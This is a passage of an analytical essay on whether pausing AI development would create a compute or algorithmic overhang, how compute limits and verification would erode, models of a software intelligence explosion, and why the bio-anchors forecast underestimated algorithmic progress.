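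He also points out that nobody expects nuclear power to jump back to its old trend line. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters now hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, back to their old level. A return to the trend line would mean costs about a million times lower than today's. The comparison is a little unfair, because the trend line is based on only a few years in the 1960s and, as Heninger admits, the trend probably wouldn't have lasted.

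The naval treaties between the world wars are another possible example of a pause followed by a jump. From 1922 they limited battleship construction while aircraft kept improving, and in the 1940s the United States built aircraft carriers rapidly. But the country was at war by then and would have built many ships even if there had been no treaties.

Heninger suggests three explanations for the lack of precedents. The first is that temporary bans rarely end completely. When a ban is about to expire, the people who won it are still there, and the industry that opposes it has less money than before. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA. The scientists who met at Asilomar the following year replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974.

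The second is that a ban ends the excitement that new technologies depend on. Investors move their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. Money can come back quickly, but rebuilding a workforce takes longer.

The third is that a ban on a technology also reduces demand for its inputs. Fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them. But AI companies are among the biggest buyers of the chips they use, so chip makers would have less reason to improve those chips if AI development paused.

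He concludes that AI development would most likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a ban, if anyone lifted it at all, though he still considers an overhang plausible. That conclusion seems a little too confident, because outside forces rarely stop a technology while its main input keeps improving. Several hundred graphs may therefore contain only a handful of real tests of an overhang, and the best of those tests did show some catching up.

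### Would the chips keep coming?

People who still expect a jump can reply that AI is unlike most of these technologies, because its main input, computation, has been getting cheaper for decades. After a five-year pause, a shipyard would pay about the same for steel, but an AI company would get several times as much computation per dollar, even if its own engineers had done nothing.

The reply was stronger when chips improved mainly because people bought computers and phones. AI now takes more than half the output of TSMC's N3 process. If AI companies stopped buying, there would be less money to develop the next generation of chips, as Heninger's third explanation predicts.

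But a pause in training wouldn't have to stop companies from selling their existing models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for AI-generated tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so customers could probably keep the chip factories busy for some time without new models. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, says the economics of the business wouldn't change even if models improved 20% to 30% more slowly, though he has a large financial interest in people believing that.

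Long-term contracts would also give suppliers good reason to keep building computing capacity through a short pause. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $518 billion on computing over about ten years, according to a Reuters report on its draft share prospectus, relayed by Inc. Russia. Anthropic must pay around 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the investment firm Invesco attributes growth in demand for computing to better models and more users. It expects a slowdown to threaten the first source while the second continues to grow. A reasonable guess, then, is that hardware would grow at half speed during a two-year pause in training. A five-year pause would hurt chip makers more, because the existing models would probably run out of new customers. A ban on using AI as well as training it would make demand collapse much sooner.

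### The reply to racing ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject the argument that developing AI as fast as possible is safer than pausing and risking a sudden jump later. According to that argument, each new system would need most of the world's chips, so nobody would have a large surplus. They respond to it in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

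Their first objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual from the human point of view, but far too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, the same chips could run a thousand systems smarter than people. They see plenty of room for such improvements because a data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

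This is possible, but the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence about AI. Paul Christiano argues that evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, whereas competing AI companies have a reason to build and sell every intermediate step.

Their second objection is more convincing. Once training ends, the chips it used are free to run copies of the new system. In the earlier example, even when the system arrived ten months sooner, there were enough chips to run about 300,000 copies. Racing ahead shrinks the deployment overhang, but not enough to be reassuring.

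They also deny that an early start would help much with safety, even if there are no thresholds. Developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want. Building more systems sooner doesn't solve that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares treat Altman's chip building as proof that his argument for speed was an excuse.

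A pause might still build up a backlog, but this suggests that someone who fears one should want to restrict chips and research too, rather than speed up development.

### Limits on compute wear out

Governments that wanted a pause would probably have to enforce it through chips, which are much easier to track than ideas. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a good deal of leverage.

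*The Closing Window*, which Peter Barnett of MIRI published in August 2026, describes how such a system could work. States would ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips, and let other countries check their compliance. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe or help build something that could.

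Better algorithms weaken the limit. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100 times the training compute the law allows. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer could train that model legally after about 50 months. At 10× a year it would take two years, and at 60×, the highest rate Barnett cites, less than 14 months. To keep the same safety margin, governments would have to cut the limit by the same factor every year, and each cut would ban training runs that had been legal.

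If training efficiency kept improving, inspectors would also eventually have to find clusters the size of a cupboard. Sixteen H100 chips, running for a year at 40% of their theoretical speed, perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run on public record used about 2,500 times as much. If efficiency improved 10× a year, a year-long run on those sixteen chips could match its results after just under three and a half years of progress, or after about seven years at 3× a year.

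The highest rates of efficiency gain probably overstate how fast a compute limit would lose its effect, because they include distillation. If a ban effectively stopped everyone from training a stronger model, there would be no stronger model to distil from. Developers with small clusters could still get better at copying existing models, but they would find it harder to reach capabilities that no model had yet shown. They would also miss most of the efficiency gains that grow with compute.

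Still, Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well to hold back progress for more than a few months. He would restrict only work that makes AI more capable in general. In the two-year pause with half-speed hardware, stopping efficiency research also shrinks the overhang, cutting the jump at the end from 45× to 5×.

Research is much harder to police than chips. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which could be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier. But those researchers might move to a country that doesn't cooperate, or join a secret state programme. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, rules for human researchers would achieve far less. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Even if governments shut down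 data centres, people would still know the methods.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties. They describe a method in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors repeat some of the work to check the records. The data centre can then show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. Efficiency gains reduce the hours such a run needs, so the records have to become more exact. Scher and Thiergart think that international agreements are probably verifiable even at short notice, given enough political will, but that most of the technical tools need years of work first.

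### The 2026 calls to slow down

Calls for a slowdown became much more prominent in 2026. In July, staff at the leading laboratories signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei also called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but stressed that he didn't want to stop training.

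The old hardware objection seems to have played little part in the debate that followed. Axios describes the obstacles as economic and geopolitical, with enormous investments at stake. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) uses "overhang" for something that advancing models create, not for a backlog of chips. Thompson thinks the laboratories may be sincere, but that a slower pace would also help them commercially by giving them time to reduce those overhangs.

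Leicht (2026) comes closest to the objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, where he considers it a blunder to halt AI development and resume later in a worse position. But he sees pacing as different, because it means choosing a speed and changing it as circumstances require. Continuous slow progress would let society get used to each new capability, leaving less to catch up on at the end.

Some proposals would also keep the chips in use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to limit the share of their compute they use to make AI more capable, and to use the rest for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

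Chips that are busy with other work can still form an overhang. In one of their illustrations, the share of chips used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. If the cap ended, a company could move those chips back and multiply its research compute by 3.4 almost at once, about as much as nine months of growth at 5× a year. It would have to turn away paying customers, so many companies would hesitate, but a company in a close race might not.

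Lifland favours a full pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The third premise wouldn't hold under that plan, because the restrictions wouldn't all end at once. For example, after a two-year pause with everything at half speed, regulators could let effective compute grow at twice its normal rate, and developers would use up the backlog in a year. But regulators could do this only if no rival was close enough to force them to go faster.

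If only one country paused, research would also continue elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. American companies coming back from a pause could likewise learn from Chinese methods, so they would catch up faster than if the whole world had stopped. ChinaTalk also argues that giving up compute sets a developer back less than people expect. At the growth rates used above, a laboratory that gave up half of its training compute would end up about three months behind where it would otherwise have been.

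Amodei's case for slowing down is most relevant to the fourth premise. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, the period when each month is most valuable has already begun, and people who wanted to hurry in 2023 to have more time during takeoff have a reason to slow down now.

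## Can one efficiency gain speed up the next?

The months-saved formula treats a tenfold gain as a one-time jump, after which efficiency improves at the same rate as before. But if the gain also speeds up research, the next gain comes sooner, and the time saved keeps growing.

An efficiency gain can speed up research by allowing more experiments. If training takes a tenth of the compute, a laboratory that could test 100 ideas a month can test 1,000 on the same chips, as long as its test models don't get more capable. A gain can also produce AI systems that are more capable or cheaper to run, which can then do more of the research themselves. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find.

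### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling, because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last.

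If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in six weeks. If each doubling needs half again as many papers as the last, but the number of researchers doubles, each takes three quarters as long as the one before. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, so something outside the model would have to stop the process first. Eth and Davidson call such acceleration without extra hardware a software intelligence explosion.

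What matters is whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the last. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is all the research effort so far, then in suitable units:

A = R^r

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many researchers, so yearly effort is c × A, where c is a constant. Efficiency then changes at this rate:

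dA/dt = r × R^(r−1) × dR/dt = r × A^(1−1/r) × c × A

Dividing by A gives its growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × r × A^(1−1/r)

A tenfold gain therefore multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 10^(1−1/r). This factor is about 2.2 at r = 1.5, exactly 1 at r = 1, and about 0.37 at r = 0.7.

Even a loop that slows down can produce a lot of progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if efficiency first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings improve efficiency roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. At r = 3, the later doublings take 19 days, 12 days and then less than eight.

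These results assume that AI does all the research and that a shortage of chips never holds it back. People still do much of the research today, so an efficiency gain mainly helps by letting the same chips run more experiments. The table shows how much this speeds up research when the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. In the middle row, people and experiments contribute equally, so doubling only the number of experiments makes research √2 times as fast. These are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

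| What a tenfold gain does for research | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04× | 0.10× | 0.22× | 0.46× |
| Makes experiments ten times cheaper | 0.12× | 0.32× | 0.68× | 1.5× |
| Multiplies all research effort by ten | 0.37× | 1× | 2.2× | 4.6× |

Each entry is the new growth rate divided by the old one. With cheaper experiments alone, progress speeds up only if r exceeds 2. At r = 1.5, cheaper experiments prevent most of the slowdown, but the laboratory still needs more staff or chips to maintain its old rate.

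The formula also assumes that a tenfold gain uses up easy ideas, as any other progress would. If a laboratory finds the gain by luck and the remaining ideas are no harder to find than before, the gain will speed up research more than the table suggests.

### What r might be

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a finding that algorithms for large problems across computing improved by a median of 28% a year. They estimate that work in computer science grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They warn that this estimate is especially uncertain.

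Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has more careful estimates for particular fields. The table lists these estimates, some as Eth and Davidson report them.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Evidence on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | Frequent measurements of each improvement |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | One average growth rate |
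| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | One average growth rate |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | One average growth rate |

Epoch AI trusts the chess estimate most, because the developers of Stockfish record the effect of every change and the number of tests they run. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so an r above 1 is possible. The image recognition estimate uses the number of people publishing papers as a rough measure of research effort, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. Economists found an r of only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so even the chess figure is high by comparison.

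These fields may not be a good guide to language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the value for language models as well as for image recognition and reinforcement learning, and finds that the likely values range from below 1 to above 1. Several estimates also measure the compute or data needed for training, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running them.

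A higher measured rate of progress raises the estimate of r, because it means the same research effort produced more improvement. Eth and Davidson think the usual figure of about 3× a year is too low because it leaves out post-training. They raise r by up to a factor of two for techniques that multiply the gains from better training, and plausibly by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measurements miss. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

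Anson Ho of Epoch AI makes the same kind of correction using his own estimate that efficiency grows 10× a year. That is 2.1 times as fast as 3× a year on a logarithmic scale, so r rises by the same factor if the estimate of research effort doesn't change. An r of 0.7 would become about 1.5. In the fully automated case, a tenfold gain would then make progress 2.2 times as fast, whereas with an r of 0.7 it would slow progress to about a third of its previous rate. Whether the loop accelerates can therefore depend on where efficiency growth falls within the central range of 3× to 10× a year.

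But all the historical data come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the improvement may have come from that growth. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware.

Gains that grow with the size of a training run are a particular problem because they raise measured efficiency without any new research. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), if algorithmic progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r would halve, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Ho thinks this problem outweighs his upward correction, and now considers an explosion less likely than before he looked into the evidence.

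### Do the big discoveries need big computers?

How much the chips matter depends partly on whether researchers can discover important methods in small experiments. Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed known improvements and sorted them into those that help at any scale and those that help only when a developer uses a lot of compute (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

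The team then tested some of these methods on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at any scale together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5×. The team estimated from the literature that the Transformer gives a gain of 10× to 50× in large runs. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent methods may account for about 99% of the total gain from past advances. He concludes that developers needed large amounts of compute to find and confirm the biggest advances, so an explosion on fixed hardware would be harder than it might seem.

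One critic replied that the review confuses the scale at which a method works best with the scale at which researchers can discover it. The three largest advances it discusses are the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. By the critic's estimate, researchers developed each of them with experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, about ten million times smaller than a frontier training run. A method that helps most at large scale can still show enough promise in small tests to justify a larger one.

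The experiments also provide little evidence about compute-dependent methods, because multi-query attention was the only one the team tested. It didn't improve the small model's loss, but it is designed to make models more efficient to run, which the team didn't measure.

The critic seems right about discovery, but another reader pointed out that the review's main finding still matters. If methods gain much of their value from larger training runs, a laboratory with fixed compute gets less from each one, however easily it makes discoveries.

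*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides better evidence on how much compute it takes to discover an innovation. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, then used the original papers to estimate the compute behind their experiments. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips from 2016.

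About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, and about half under a separate cap on total operations, set at the compute used to train GPT-2. Nine took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these nine still needed many chips, since a method for coordinating a cluster is hard to test without one.

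Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed a method working at scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, so somebody has to pay for large tests to find the ones that work. Barnett's catalogue also gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment, so half of the innovations could represent much more or much less than half of the progress.

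The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also been rising, by about 2.5× a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A large laboratory could easily supply that much for one idea, but a limit on its chips would affect it if it were testing thousands.

### Whether more thinking can replace more chips

AI research needs both thought and experiments, and economists have a standard way to describe what happens when only one of them increases. In this setting, the speed of research Y depends on compute K and cognitive labour L:

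Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below 0, extra labour can't fully make up for missing compute. As L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term with L vanishes and Y approaches 2^(1/|ρ|). At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today's researchers. At ρ = −0.4, the limit is about six times.

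Epoch AI used a value close to −0.4, based on how well machines replace workers in American manufacturing. It argued that, with this value, an explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Research would by then be near its maximum speed, so progress would slow as ideas kept getting harder to find.

Tom Davidson answers this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He doubts that data from factories apply, because those studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's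 best.

He also argues that research depends on experiments, and that chips matter only for running them. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow during the loop, so the economists' calculation, which holds one fixed, doesn't apply.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that efficiency gains don't increase the number of those experiments. Davidson points out that the number the world could run fell over the previous decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. Josephson thinks this argument overlooks how much bigger "small" experiments have become. A test on a few hundred H100s is small next to a frontier run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier.

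Both points seem partly right. Laboratories don't need a frontier-sized run for every idea, but they have never had to keep improving their methods for long without larger experiments. Davidson accepts that compute limits progress to some extent and thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the limit makes little difference until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

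In 2025 he put the chance of a very large explosion at 10% to 40%. He defined this as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. At recent growth rates, that increase would take a little over four years. Ho of Epoch AI gives a similar amount of software progress about a 15% chance. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Davidson's group, estimates a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

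Chips won't stay fixed, and AI could help design and make them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy where progress in one field helps others and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% elsewhere leads to growth without limit within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in their model if automation spreads quickly enough, which is a big assumption.

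### A million researchers at once

Even with plenty of chips, a million AI researchers might not be much more useful than a hundred thousand. Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual growth models miss this problem. In these models, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but a large enough group can still make progress arbitrarily fast.

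His example is a robot factory that tries to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. Training runs have the same problem. A laboratory can run more of them side by side, but it can't start the second step of a calculation before it has finished the first. The researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work.

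Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research a laboratory can usefully do at one time. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise this limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If it rises faster than efficiency but more slowly than the number of researchers, an explosion happens more slowly. If it rises more slowly than efficiency, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

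AI systems should be easier to organise than people, since a new copy starts with everything the others know. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that repetition and wasted effort will increase as developers add agents and compute, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

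Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so Trammell doesn't claim that it will prevent an explosion. But his argument weakens any forecast that relies on r alone. An r of 1.5 means that extra research effort has brought good returns over the range people have observed, but laboratories have never had a million researchers working on the same problem.

AI systems doing research could also run short of good training data. Present models learn today's techniques from vast amounts of human writing and code, but no such material will exist for a technique an AI has just invented. Forethought expects the AI systems to make their own examples, which would take some time and compute. It thinks data problems are unlikely to more than double the length of an explosion. They would slow every step by roughly the same proportion, so each step could still take less time than the one before.

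### How much AI speeds up research now

The public evidence on how close laboratories are to automated research comes largely from the laboratories themselves. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure.

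*RSI Is the New AGI* collects some outside reactions to Anthropic's account of its productivity. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw some marketing in it as well as "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Matthew Barnett, now a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, named data and compute as bottlenecks.

Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If writing code takes a quarter of a researcher's time, an AI that does it instantly makes the researcher at most a third more productive, and less if the researcher has to check the code. The gain could be larger if faster coding makes new kinds of experiment worthwhile. The 26% figure covers more than code, but a project that Claude leads may still be delayed until people approve it and chips are available to run it.

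METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) attributes much of the confusion in this debate to people using "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. An AI that writes most of a company's code already improves itself in a loose sense, but the growth condition above assumes that the AI does all the research.

Forethought suggests a more useful milestone, the point where a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. A company could estimate this by giving some projects to people without recent AI tools and similar projects to AI working alone. Anthropic's figures can't show how close the company is to this milestone, because people and AI worked together on nearly everything the figures cover.

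### An experiment that would settle more of it

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. That would show when extra agents start to duplicate work. Ho would also like to see how progress changes when researchers are short of compute.

A laboratory could test both in one experiment by randomly giving each team 100 or 1,000 agents and 100 or 1,000 chips, with the same starting code and deadline. If ten times as many agents triple the speed of progress with the same number of chips, labour can replace a good deal of compute. If they increase it by only 10%, while ten times as many chips quadruple it, the feedback loop will depend mainly on how much efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for each experiment.

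The teams would then have to continue for several rounds, using each efficiency gain to run more agents and experiments on the same chips. If each halving of training compute takes less time than the one before, the loop is accelerating. If each takes longer, r is probably too low or one of the bottlenecks is already limiting progress.

Finally, the laboratory would need to try the winning methods in a training run at least a thousand times larger than any the teams had used, because the agents might have found only tricks that help small models. A single test would cover a limited range of efficiency and one generation of agents, so r could still fall later as ideas run out. But it would measure r for AI systems doing AI research, rather than guessing it from chess programs and image classifiers.

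## What goes wrong in forecasts that assume a fixed rate of algorithmic progress?

Forecasters have to assume how fast algorithmic efficiency will grow, and the simplest assumption is a fixed yearly rate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used one and gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most recent forecasts give earlier dates, and much of the difference comes from the rate she chose.

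### How Cotra arrived at 2050

Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she first estimated how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 methods, then how soon better methods, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make training it affordable.

To estimate the compute requirement, she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce one. She estimated how much computation a brain does from birth to age 32, and how much all nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She also estimated the computation needed to train a neural network that performs as many operations a second as the brain. That amount depends on the network's horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the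 network better or worse. A short horizon is between one second and 17 minutes, a medium one goes up to 12 days, and a long one up to 32 years. The genome anchor assumes a long horizon and a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median compute with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Limit on total efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% | 3.5 years | 100× |
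| Network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000× |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

She acknowledged that she had little evidence for the halving times. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also used Paul Christiano's summary of an older study of six fields, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She chose slower rates than these because researchers had worked directly on those narrow problems, each with a clear benchmark, and nobody can work that way on a transformative model that doesn't exist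 yet.

Each anchor also limits how much efficiency can ever improve. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote Cotra as reasoning that if a transformative model needs little compute to begin with, there is probably less left to save. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, efficiency in her model stops improving after about 45 years, and hardware stops getting cheaper after about 50. After that, larger runs become affordable only as the economy grows.

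Combining all this gave Cotra an 8% chance that developers could afford the necessary compute before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### What the slow rate did to the date

If the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, it falls 16-fold in a decade, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. If it falls threefold every year, it falls about 59,000-fold in a decade, or 4.8 orders of magnitude.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks Cotra's main mistake was her assumed rate of algorithmic progress. He relies on John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts' assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute grows 3.6× a year, while Epoch AI's figures give 10.7×. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she left out the growing length of training runs and assumed that algorithmic efficiency would rise 30% a year, when Epoch AI's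 figure was 200%. The efficiency error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

Alexander writes that correcting efficiency alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. A simplified version of her model supports this, but only without the limit on total efficiency gains. It assumes that the largest training run in 2020 used 10^23 FLOP and that a transformative model would need 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods. Training compute grows 2.7× a year until 2025, which is the 3.6× growth rate with efficiency gains removed. After 2025 it grows 1.9× a year, because Cotra assumes that spending doubles every two years and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. This calculation is illustrative and is not Cotra's own result.

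| Efficiency growth | Limit on total gain | Developers reach the requirement in |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | None | 2049 |
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 1,000× | 2050 |
| 3× a year | None | 2035 |
| 3× a year | 1,000× | 2050 |

Cotra limited efficiency gains to 1,000× for her most heavily weighted anchor, and that limit cancels the whole effect of the faster rate. Efficiency supplies three of the twelve orders of magnitude however fast it grows, and developers have to wait until 2050 for compute to supply the other nine. At 3× a year, the field would have used up the thousandfold gain by 2026. Anyone who updates the model therefore has to raise the limit as well as the rate. If there is no limit and training compute also grows at Epoch AI's rate of about 3.6× a year throughout, the date becomes 2032.

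Alexander attributes the slow rate to the task: matching AlexNet was easy, with few improvements left to find, while the frontier is hard. This is plausible, but his corrected figure of 3× is uncertain. At the 1.7× a year implied by Byrnes's breakdown of nanochat, the date without a limit would be 2042, about halfway between the dates given by Cotra's rate and Alexander's.

Cotra wasn't unusually cautious for her time. In a 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters predicted hardware prices, spending on the largest AI experiment and efficiency on image classification. When Hadshar and her co-authors put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, it gave only a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. By 2023, some of these forecasts were already inaccurate. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022.

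### Models in which research drives progress

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff that extends Cotra's framework by letting AI speed up its own development. Alexander reports that this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When Crox entered Epoch AI's figures for growth in compute and efficiency, the date moved forward another thirteen years, to 2030. A model with a realistic research process can still be badly wrong if its initial rate of efficiency growth is too low.

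GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, also calculates how much people invest in AI. Investment pays for chips and research, the resulting AI automates more of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model therefore calculates efficiency growth instead of assuming a fixed rate, and how much that growth changes the arrival date of advanced AI depends on the user's assumptions about returns to research and automation. If investment falls, efficiency and the supply of chips both grow more slowly.

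In the AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, efficiency depends on research effort, which combines programming, experiments and skill at choosing good experiments. As AI systems take over more of this work, efficiency rises faster. Research matters so much in the model that, in Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's delayed training run set progress back only days, while limits on research would set it back months.

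This model also has to convert effective compute into ability, which it measures by the length of coding tasks an AI can complete. Users can change how much harder or easier each doubling of that length is than the one before. If every doubling takes the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, ten doublings take ten times as many as the first. If each takes 10% fewer than the one before, ten doublings take only 6.5 times as many, and if each takes 10% more, they take 16 times as many. A forecaster can therefore drop the assumption of a fixed rate of efficiency growth and still have a date that depends mostly on one uncertain number, the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next.

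### Rates that are wrong, or measure the wrong thing

Even a carefully measured rate leaves a wide range of possible dates. For language models, Ho and colleagues published a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the time it takes the compute requirement to halve. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and a capability is six orders of magnitude of effective compute away. The capability would arrive in 2.4 years if the requirement halved every 2 months, and in about seven years if it halved every 22. If compute grew only 2.5× a year, the slower estimate would rise to nearly eleven years while the faster one would hardly change, because more of the gain would have to come from efficiency.

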